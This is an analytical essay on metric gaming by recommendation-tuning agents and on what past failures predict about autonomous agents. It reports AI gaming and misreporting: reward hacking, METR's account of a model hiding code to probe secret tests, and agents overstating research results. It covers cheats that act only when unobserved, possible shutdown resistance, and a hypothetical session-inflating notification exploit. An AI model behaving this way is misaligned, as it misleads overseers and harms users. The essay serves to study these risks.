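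Jiang and colleagues don't give the weights. The table applies the formula to their results with every weight set to 1 and sales value as the only core metric. The guardrails are watch time, sales from live streams, and total sales and orders on the platform.

| Strategy | Change in sales value (%) | Sum of guardrail losses | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts' final version | 2.679 | 0.729 | 1.950 |
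| Agent's 1st | 1.123 | 1.667 | −0.544 |
| Agent's 2nd | 2.566 | 1.370 | 1.196 |
| Agent's 3rd | 2.902 | 0.108 | 2.794 |
| Agent's 4th | 3.253 | 0 | 3.253 |
| Agent's 5th | 4.829 | 0 | 4.829 |

The agent's fifth strategy raised sales value by 4.829 percent, with a confidence interval from 2.38 to 7.27. The experts' gain was about 2.68 percent, with an interval from −0.22 to 5.58. If these are 95 percent intervals from independent tests, the agent's lead of 2.15 points has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so chance could explain it. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on all four guardrails, but every interval includes zero, so sales from live streams, for example, may have fallen by 0.43 percent.

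Orders rose by only 1.053 percent. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average order value rose by about 3.7 percent. People may have found products they liked better, or the app may have shown them more expensive ones. The reported metrics can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include returns or buyer satisfaction.

The formula also discounts noisy results, which is sensible for gains but gives the least weight to the harms that are hardest to measure. The second strategy lowered sales from live streams by 1.136 percent, with an interval from −2.51 to 0.24. If ρ for that measurement were 0.3, the penalty would shrink to 0.34.

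The language model, GLM-5.1, stays fixed, as do its prompts and the rules for tuning. The system stores what it learns as records of its experience. When Jiang and colleagues removed these records, another language model's rating of the quality of the agent's proposals fell from 8.1 to 6.4. An investigator who wanted to freeze this system would therefore have to stop it from adding to its records. Together, the model, the records and the live tests pass the causal test for sales. If a strategy stopped raising sales, the next results would show it and the agent would propose something else.

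### How much of the job other systems take over

In *AgenticRecTune*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tunes numbers like X's reply weight for Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. One agent proposes settings, another criticizes them and keeps the best, and a third writes the code and schedules the A/B test. Two more draw lessons from the results and store them for the next round. Wu and colleagues say the system no longer needs human effort, though a user still has to review each test before it starts. Its largest reported gain was a 3.43 percent rise in a measure of the feed's diversity, and engagement also rose slightly. So agents push a feed toward whatever metrics the company gives them, which need not be clicks.

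At YouTube, agents can rewrite the reward itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that divide the work. One proposes changes to the ranking model and tests them on stored data. The other runs once a day, chooses which candidates to try on live users and ends the experiments that look unpromising. People supply the initial idea and review the final metrics.

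To change the reward, the first agent searches user logs for behavior that predicts engagement and drafts a new formula. It then tests the formula offline, for instance by measuring how well a model trained on the new reward predicts long watches. One formula added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In a live test, that formula raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17 percent.

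This combines two processes that were separate in the Composer case, where Cursor's staff wrote the reward that Composer exploited. If YouTube's ranking model exploited a reward that an agent had written, the loophole would have originated in the selection loop, and the model would have learned to exploit it in the training loop. Wang and colleagues report no such case.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a second Kuaishou system, which automates the most steps. Its agents propose ideas, write the production code, launch the tests and decide whether to keep, extend or discard each change. In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live users and 10 did well enough for a full launch. The launches in the main feed increased the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.561 percent.

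AgentX also revises its own agents' instructions. A language model evaluates past work and diagnoses what went wrong, and another agent edits the instructions accordingly. The system keeps the edit if the new version scores higher on the same set of tasks. Five rounds raised the idea-generating agent's score from 75 to 98 percent. This process optimizes the agents that run the experiments, using a language model's score as the proxy.

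| System | What it changes | What the agents decide | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B Agent | Recommendation strategies and their settings | What to test, how well it did, what to try next | Block system-level risks |
| AgenticRecTune | Weights and thresholds | Which settings to propose, what to learn from the results | Review each test before it starts |
| YouTube's system | Training method, model structure and reward | Which candidates to try live and when to stop | Supply the idea, review the final metrics |
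| AgentX | Ranking rules, models and its own instructions | Which ideas to propose, how to build them, whether a test succeeded | Approve ideas, review moderate guardrail losses |

Another paper, *EvoRec* (2026), describes a system that improves its recommendation model "without human intervention". People still have a role in the four systems in the table, mostly at the start and end of the process.

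### Gaming a score without training

A model with fixed parameters can still learn to game a metric if it sees its scores and tries again. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the learning happens in the context, the text the model reads before answering. For example, a model might write a post, see how many replies it drew, and revise it to draw more. After several rounds, the post could become provocative.

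In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), researchers had a language model revise essays in response to an evaluator that was also a language model. The evaluator's scores went up while human raters' scores went down. The severity of this divergence depended on model size and the amount of shared context, in ways the researchers found counterintuitive. AgentX revises its own instructions in a similar way, so a score of 98 percent from a model is weak evidence that people would find the ideas that much better.

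*COBALT* (2026) tested newer models on programming tasks in which some test cases were wrong. The models could edit only their own code, not the tests, so a model that had written a correct program had to leave it unchanged despite false feedback. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it. An agent that reads A/B results faces the same difficulty when a number is wrong or misleading, because it has to trust its own reasoning over the measurement.

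*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to exploit a flawed score: updating a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising text that the model keeps from one task to the next. Wahi shows that the methods can't be ranked by vulnerability in general from how far each moves a system from its starting point. Each method favors different behavior, so it also matters where the scoring is flawed. A/B Agent combines selection with stored text, so its fixed parameters alone don't make it safer.

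### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to do a creator's or marketer's job. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them, and the model then trained on the message most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what each person thought of the messages.

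The table shows results for the second method. The gain is how many points above 50 percent the trained model scored in contests with its untrained version. GPT-4o looked for false claims in the messages, and El and Zou used human evaluators to check its accuracy.

| Task | Model | Gain | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
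| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models had instructions to be truthful, and the training did not reward false statements as such. But a trained model described one product as silicone when the source did not give its material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

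The most quotable result, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is the change from 1.66 to 4.79 percent in the first row. In the last row, Llama became both more popular and more accurate, so the tradeoff is common in these experiments but not inevitable. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7 percent.

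In a comparison of sales pitches by Llama, real people preferred the trained version 520 times out of 925 (56.2 percent). This shows the gain in persuasion carried over from the simulated audience, at least for sales.

A platform that received such messages would see only that creators' posts were doing better and becoming less accurate, which looks like outside actors adapting. In fact, an audience would be repeatedly choosing the better of two messages, and the model would be training on the winners. Whoever decided to train the model for popularity would clearly have set the goal, but nobody would have had to decide to publish anything false.

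### Research agents that cheat or overstate

The company that runs an experiment also needs an honest report of the result. Tests of agents on programming and research tasks suggest that it may not always get one.

In June 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) reported finding more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

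The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It also noted that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't describe the model alone. (OpenAI had the right to review the report, but METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

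There is evidence that agents misreport honest tests as well as cheat on hidden ones. OpenAI acknowledged instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its safety documentation, according to R&D World. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", described an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best of them achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. They overstated their findings in their write-ups.

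### More tests and more variants

These systems allow more experiments. Each AgentX worker ran about 12 at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. YouTube went from running one to ten experiments a week to running roughly a hundred.

Agents don't necessarily run individual tests faster than people do. Jiang and colleagues report that A/B Agent worked 1.75 times as fast as the experts because it took 8 days instead of 14. But the experts ran ten rounds, or one every 1.4 days, while the agent ran five, or one every 1.6 days. The agent saved time by needing fewer rounds. A test on live users still takes a day or two to produce a usable result, however quickly an agent can propose the next idea.

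None of these papers measures the effect on slow harms, so the likely effect described here is an inference. If a change caused a harm that took six months to become visible, a company working at AgentX's rate of ten successful changes every three weeks would launch about 87 more changes in the meantime. Anyone looking for the cause would then have far more changes to search through.

More variants also mean stronger selection. In the earlier example of a team that ships its top-scoring version, testing 100 versions instead of 10 raises the winner's expected true value from 1.09 to 1.77 and its lasting mismatch from 0.54 to 0.89. The product is better, but it also raises the metric more for the wrong reasons. With other kinds of error, the true value can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this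 pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, and proposes selecting less aggressively.

Agents don't automatically explore a wider range of ideas. Unless YouTube's agent was explicitly told to innovate, it would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. When told to, it proposed new model structures and rewards. In two weeks it also found settings that improved two metrics at once, which people had failed to do in several months. About 2.7 percent of AgentX's ideas reached full launch, compared with 5.1 percent of engineers' ideas, but AgentX made up for this by proposing more ideas.

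### Agents that know how the metric works

Unlike an ordinary click predictor, the new agents have information about the A/B tests used to evaluate them. The prompt for AgenticRecTune has a place for the main business metrics and an explanation of how the team evaluates experiments. YouTube's agents receive a list of metrics in order of importance, and the one that chooses live experiments also receives the guardrail limits. Engineers provide this information because an agent needs it to balance several goals.

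The same information would help an agent exploit the metric. Suppose a company wants more sessions per user and, like Bing, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity. An agent that knows this definition could propose sending a notification 31 minutes after someone leaves. People who return would start a new session instead of continuing the old one, so the metric would rise even if they got nothing more out of the app. Someone on a product team could think of this too, but might be too embarrassed to suggest it.

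No paper on these recommendation agents reports such a case. METR's results show that a capable model will sometimes exploit the details of a scoring system, but its tasks gave the model a chance to attack the test itself. A live platform offers fewer such chances. AgentX, for instance, can change only parameters on an approved list, and in its offline research ordinary code reads the results from the logs, so a language model can't invent them. These precautions prevent an agent from falsifying the metric, but it could still find a change that raises the metric without helping anyone.

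### Who distrusts a good result

Bing's staff distrusted a rise in revenue that came from a bug, and some of OpenAI's testers distrusted the flattering ChatGPT update but were overruled. No one has the job of questioning apparent gains in A/B Agent, where, according to Jiang and colleagues, the human experts don't intervene in judgments about benefits.

One can infer that if Bing's bug had appeared in one of A/B Agent's tests, with revenue as the core metric and no early loss on a guardrail, the formula would have given it an excellent score and the agent would have stored it as a success. In two of the three parts of the app that Jiang and colleagues studied, about half of the agent's proposals drew on experience from another part. A false success could therefore spread to other parts of the app.

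Such bugs are plausible because AgentX's coding agent sometimes invented the names of data fields before engineers made it look them up. The code looked reasonable and could pass a superficial review, but it would have read the wrong data.

Human approval of ideas can only partly replace distrust of results, because it happens before there are any results. AgentX's records also suggest that this stage mostly catches technical obstacles. Of 268 rejected ideas, 64.7 percent were rejected because another experiment was already using the same setting. Only 1.2 percent, or about three ideas, were rejected mainly because the reasoning was weak or the idea looked likely to harm a guardrail or have no effect. More ideas may have been weak, since the system recorded only one reason per idea and gave most of the technical reasons priority.

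Some skepticism about experimental results can be automated. When AgentX tests new model designs offline, an agent has to state in advance how a change should work and what should appear in the training logs if it does. In one case, a new component improved the model's accuracy score by 0.0003, but the logs showed that the component was almost inactive. The system did not record the gain, though a careless human team might well have. After a one-line repair, the component worked as described and the gain rose to 0.0022.

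*AgentX* doesn't include this rule in its criteria for keeping a change on live users. Those criteria require a large enough and statistically significant gain on the main metric and no unacceptable damage elsewhere. Even if the rule applied, a notification sent after 31 minutes would pass, because the rule tests whether a change works the way its designer claimed.

In another case, AgentX identified the right danger but may not have removed it. Its agents tried to increase watch time by promoting videos that people share, save or replay. The first test produced only a weak gain, and the evaluating agent suggested that the rule was also promoting bait-like content. The next version added what the agents called a quality gate:

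score = base score × (1 + β × max(P − τ, 0))

Here P measures the sharing, saving and replaying, τ is a threshold, and β depends on how active the user is. The gate uses the same signal that bait can inflate, so with τ = 0.5, a useful video with P = 0.4 gets no boost, while bait with P = 0.9 gets a larger one than a good video with P = 0.6. The new version also used a base score that favored watch time, which may have held back bait that people quickly abandon. Watch time rose by 0.071 percent and the guardrails remained stable, so the system stored the approach as a lesson for later. The reported results don't directly measure whether the promoted videos were any good.

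A company could test how well its agents question misleading metrics by planting a change it knows to be bad. It could deliberately give a small group of consenting users poor search results, as Bing's bug did by accident, and have the agent judge the experiment without telling it what had changed. If the agent asked why revenue rose, it would be doing part of the work that Bing's staff did. If it recommended a wider launch, the company would still need someone to do that work.

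## What each kind of case predicts about autonomous agents

Nobody can observe the agents that companies will run in five years, so people predict their behavior from systems that have already failed. The full argument has five steps.

1. A deployed system raised its metric while the outcome behind the metric got worse.
2. A particular process caused this.
3. The same process will act on autonomous agents.
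4. Nothing about agents, or about the people who run them, will stop it from having the same effect.
5. Therefore autonomous agents will probably game their metrics too.

People often skip step 2, although the conclusion depends on it. If training caused the failure, step 3 is easy to defend, because companies also train agents by reinforcement learning. A failure caused by a product team or by spammers doesn't show that an agent would game a metric without their help.

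Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, makes roughly this argument from two cases: ChatGPT's confident false statements, and a program that played the racing game CoastRunners by collecting points instead of trying to finish. Dung first checks that the problem lies in the model's goals and not in a lack of skill. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may just be bad at chess. But the racing program ignored the race because it was good at finding points, and a less capable one might have raced as intended.

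Dung concludes that misalignment is hard to predict and remedy, is the usual result of machine learning, and will get harder to prevent as systems improve. Both cases are failures of trained models, so step 3 causes little trouble. If Dung had started from Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction, whose weights people chose, the same steps would have led to a conclusion about companies like Facebook.

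### Cases located in the model

Cursor's Composer learned in training to make broken tool calls. Its case supports the prediction that an agent trained with reinforcement learning will learn to exploit flaws in its reward that the designers missed, provided it sometimes stumbles on them. Jackson and colleagues warn that every step between collecting users' data and computing the reward gives a model something to exploit. An agent that works on a task for hours will go through more of these steps.

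A comparison of two related models comes closer to isolating the effect of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of a benchmark's tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one family of models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives the same figure for R1-Zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero. So reinforcement learning can make exploitation much more common, but developers can build capable models that do not exploit these particular flaws.

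*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that models with very different motivations can behave identically in training, so reward-seeking behavior does not by itself show what goal a model has learned. Predictions that agents will seek power therefore need evidence beyond cases like Composer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive".

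### Cases located in the firm

Facebook kept its interaction formula despite warnings from its own staff, and OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT mainly because it did well in an A/B test. These cases predict which agents developers will keep. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats developers' testing as a second round of selection after training. Training may favor a model that exploits its reward, and tests before release should remove that model, but only if they detect the exploitation.

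Suppose a developer has 100 candidate agents, of which 80 are honest, 16 cheat openly, and 4 cheat only when nobody seems to be checking. A test catches 90 percent of the open cheats and 10 percent of the selective ones.

| | Honest | Open cheats | Selective cheats | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| After the test | 80 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 6% |

The test has done a lot of good, but it has also raised selective cheats' share of the remaining cheats from 20 to 69 percent, so the cheating that is left is harder to find. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until agents pass, the agents may learn to behave well only in tests.

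*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied selection by score in coding agents. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The paper measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones.

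An outer program chose which version of the code an agent would improve next. When the program always kept the version with the best visible score, the agent Codex had its largest gap between proxy and goal. Another agent, OpenCode, did better on the hidden tests under this rule than under a search that explored several branches. Keeping the top scorer can therefore widen the gap, but doesn't always.

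Failures of this kind are little help in predicting what an agent will do once it is in use. A company can release a bad agent, just as it can release a bad button, because the metrics looked good.

### Cases located outside the firm

Search spam and web pages written to steer AI answers both predict that people will try to manipulate agents. When an agent chooses a product or supplier for someone, sellers have a reason to study what it responds to.

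Outside actors will also use agents to adapt to metrics. In the earlier link-buying example, the search engine could exclude spammers who got links cheaply only by excluding some honest pages too. If agents made links that cheap for everyone, the number of links would no longer distinguish good pages from bad ones, even though each agent had done only what its owner asked.

An agent that learns from an audience may go further than its owner asked. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that harmful content increased in 9 of 10 comparisons. They measured populist rhetoric as well as false claims, and the share of one model's election messages that used it rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent. The share of posts that encouraged harmful behavior rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The results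 support a prediction about agents that train on an audience's choices, but not about an agent with fixed parameters that writes posts on request.

### Why the location might not matter

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep what works. Trial and error helps far less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure success. Christiano expects the measures to diverge from what people care about as the search for measurable results gets more powerful. For example, companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would lower reported crime by suppressing complaints.

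The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. These systems would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano says this worry holds whether the trial and error consists of automatic updates to a model or engineers adjusting an automated company.

Andrew Critch developed a related idea in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though different people may lead at different times.

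In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the ending is the same because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who helped with the concept, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular firms' choices do.

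A process like this would defeat the method of freezing one component at a time, much as Filan's hidden backup does, because a company's need for growth can act through whichever component is still running. Experiments by Gao and colleagues give this view some support. They over-optimized a proxy both by training a model on it and by picking the model's answers that scored highest on it, and the true score fell either way.

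Both writers still treat the location as relevant. Critch sees agent-focused and process-focused explanations as complementary, like chemistry and biology. The first kind suggests giving agents better preferences, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure. Christiano thinks influence-seeking may be less likely to emerge if developers avoid training a whole system end to end, because people would then understand its reasoning better.

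### Why failures driven by people might say little about agents

Bing's bug would have raised queries and revenue even on a search engine with no machine learning. The case would look the same whether or not trained agents tend to exploit their rewards, so it isn't evidence either way.

This view also seemed to have theoretical support in 2020, when *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* defined a strategic form of misalignment and proved that most learning algorithms then in use did not have it. The paper added that careless use of the same technology could produce this misalignment. The proof is less reassuring about current agents because it covers the algorithms in common use in 2020. Kuaishou's A/B Agent, for example, plans each change from the measured effects of the last.

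Some people also expect customers and regulators to get rid of bad agents. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as predicting "huge pressures" from both. Anyone who relies on this has to account for the failures of firms, because they are evidence about how well people choose. In OpenAI's A/B test, for example, users preferred the flattering version.

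### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Christiano and Critch ask whether measurable goals will displace the goals people actually have when agents do much of the work. Their opponents ask what an agent will do when nobody has selected it for bad behavior. Facebook's formula is good evidence on the first question but poor evidence on the second, and both sides could agree to that.

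They would still disagree about whether people will keep noticing failures and fixing them. Christiano expects this to work "for a while", until the job becomes too complicated for people and they hand it over to systems that also learn by trial and error against some measurable target. A/B Agent is a small step in that direction, since the human experts who review its strategies don't judge the strategies' benefits.

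In Critch's story, too, software that really served a company's owners would warn them long before the water ran out. The story works only if owners stop checking on their software because checks slow the company down, and if they can't agree with their competitors to slow down together. Someone who expects the checks to survive competition can reasonably treat a firm's bad choices as a management problem, while someone who doesn't will see them as an early stage of something worse.

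### How far one case should move an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much the location matters. Let H be the hypothesis that agents trained by reinforcement learning will commonly exploit flaws in their rewards without anyone telling them to. The rule is

odds after the case = odds before × (chance of the case if H is true / chance of the case if H is false)

Suppose someone starts with even odds. The chances below are invented, and the last row assumes that a failure has only one of the two causes.

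| Cause of the failure | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Ratio | Belief in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm kept a bad variant | 44% | 40% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Training found an exploit | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| One or the other, but nobody knows which | 74% | 50% | 1.48 | 60% |

A case barely changes a person's belief if it was about equally likely whether or not the belief is true. A failure with an unknown cause raises the belief to 60 percent, and a later finding about the cause should move it up to 75 or down to 52. So learning the cause can be as informative as discovering the failure.

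The ratio depends on both the case and the hypothesis. Facebook's formula, for example, might have a ratio of 1.1 for H but 3 for the hypothesis that developers will keep a high-scoring agent after their own staff object to it.

A person's conclusion also depends on how likely they thought H was before seeing the case. According to Transformer, some AI safety researchers in an informal 2021 survey put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5 percent, while others put it above 95 percent. If they held those views about H, a case with a ratio of 3 would move a person at 5 percent to 14 percent and a person at 95 percent to 98 percent, so they would still disagree almost completely.

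### Ten cases from one industry

If ten cases were independent, one could multiply their likelihood ratios. If each ratio were 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 2.6, which would raise a belief from 50 to 72 percent. If each were 3, the combined ratio would be about 59,000, which would raise the same belief close to certainty.

Ten failures at social media companies are not independent, because the companies sell advertising, rank by engagement and copy one another's features, and the public often learns of their failures through leaks. If all ten had copied the same formula, the other nine failures would be likely after the first whether or not H is true. Their likelihood ratios would be close to 1, and belief in H would stay near 75 percent.

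Most real sets of cases fall somewhere between these extremes. A common correction treats n cases with a correlation of ρ between them as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. At a ratio of 3 each, they would raise belief to about 88 percent.

El and Zou's 9 results out of 10 should be discounted in the same way. All ten comparisons use one of two base models, and a single model simulated every audience while another did all the checking for harmful content. If the checking model tended to flag livelier writing as harmful, many of the results would shift together. El and Zou had people check its accuracy, which makes this less likely. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a similar danger when a company uses several copies of an agent to check one another's work. The copies may agree only because they share a weakness, and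 their agreement then looks like confirmation.

Cases that share the cause a hypothesis proposes can still be good evidence for it, as long as they don't also share the rival causes. Composer exploited a reward based on real users' reactions, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained exploited ratings from simulated users. Both involved reinforcement learning on a language model, but the developers, tasks and flaws were different, so together they are better evidence for H than ten feeds would be.

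### What may fail to carry over

Step 4 of the argument assumes that agents will resemble past systems in the ways that matter. They may differ, for example, in how quickly people can correct them. Cursor can replace Composer in about five hours and OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but Facebook kept a heavy weight on reshares for about two years. The speed of correction depended at least as much on the company's willingness as on the technology.

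It also depends on someone noticing. Composer's users can tell when it fails them, but an agent that works unattended may have nobody to complain. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on its author's experience, says agents often oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, where mistakes are also hardest to spot.

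Dung raises the possibility that a very capable agent with the wrong goal might resist attempts to change it or shut it down, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. Feeds offer no precedent for such resistance. A good record of fixing small failures would not be entirely reassuring either, because, as Christiano notes, a society that catches every small failure early may never have a medium-sized one to warn it of a large one.

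Agents also differ from feeds in how much information they have about their designers' intentions. A click predictor has no information about why the company wants clicks. A language model can read the specification and can often predict what its user would object to. That information could prevent exploits that come from misunderstanding, but the agents in *SpecBench* had the full specification and still left large gaps. One agent's compiler was actually a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

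Models that know how they are graded can be more prone to hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could predict what an automatic grader would accept. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters learned little about the grader and had a hacking rate of only 8 percent. Obvious hacking appeared only in models that had learned to predict the grader. Instruction training seemed to strengthen that ability, while safety behavior partly kept models from using it. So an agent may know how to cheat and not do it, and past failures of click predictors can't show how often agents will hold back.

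Greater capability could make gaming more or less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they receive, but Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. According to Dung, a more capable model may generalize better from people's feedback, but it may also find loopholes that nobody thought of.

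The studies conflict partly because of what they count as reward hacking. A weak model can pass tests of single features but fail to make the features work together because it lacks programming skill. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking, but by Dung's reasoning it is no more a sign of a wrong goal than losing at chess. The smaller gaps therefore show that stronger models write better programs, not that they are less inclined to cheat.

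It helps to separate two factors:

rate of exploitation = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it

Suppose a weak agent finds 10 percent of the available exploits and uses half of those, or 5 percent of the total. A stronger agent finds 80 percent. If it understands and respects what its designers want, and uses only a twentieth of what it finds, it uses 4 percent of the total. If it uses a quarter of what it finds, it uses 20 percent. A more capable agent finds more exploits almost by definition, but how capability affects the share it uses depends on training.

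Companies also give stronger agents bigger tasks. In *SpecBench*, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Users could therefore be no better off with a stronger agent if its task is much larger.

The same uncertainty limits what we can infer from a lack of cases. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found only weak evidence that models learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Models may rarely do this, or the models of 2023 may not yet have been goal-directed enough to show it. Both explanations predict few cases among weak systems, so the shortage hardly favors either.

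The table applies the argument to each kind of case.

| Case type | Supported prediction | Unsupported prediction | Observation that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exploited a reward (Composer) | Reinforcement learning will find flaws in agents' rewards | Agents will pursue reward or power in every setting | Agents trained on flawed rewards leave exploits alone even when nobody is checking |
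| A firm kept a bad variant (Facebook's interaction formula) | Developers will sometimes keep agents that score well for bad reasons | The agents will game metrics on their own | Release records show developers regularly rejecting top scorers that do badly on the real goal |
| Training and selection rewarded the same thing (the flattering ChatGPT update) | A release test that repeats the training reward will miss what training got wrong | Better selection alone would have prevented the failure | The finalists that OpenAI rejected turn out to be much less flattering |
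| Outsiders adapted (search spam) | People will try to steer agents, and will use agents to game rankings | Agents will deceive audiences that they have neither training nor instructions to win over | Agents with fixed parameters and honest instructions become deceptive when they compete for a ranking |
| Agents ran the experiments (A/B Agent) | Agents will repeat a firm's mistakes if they trust the same metrics | Agents will look for loopholes in a metric's definition | An agent proposes a change that raises the metric only through its definition, or questions a planted false success |
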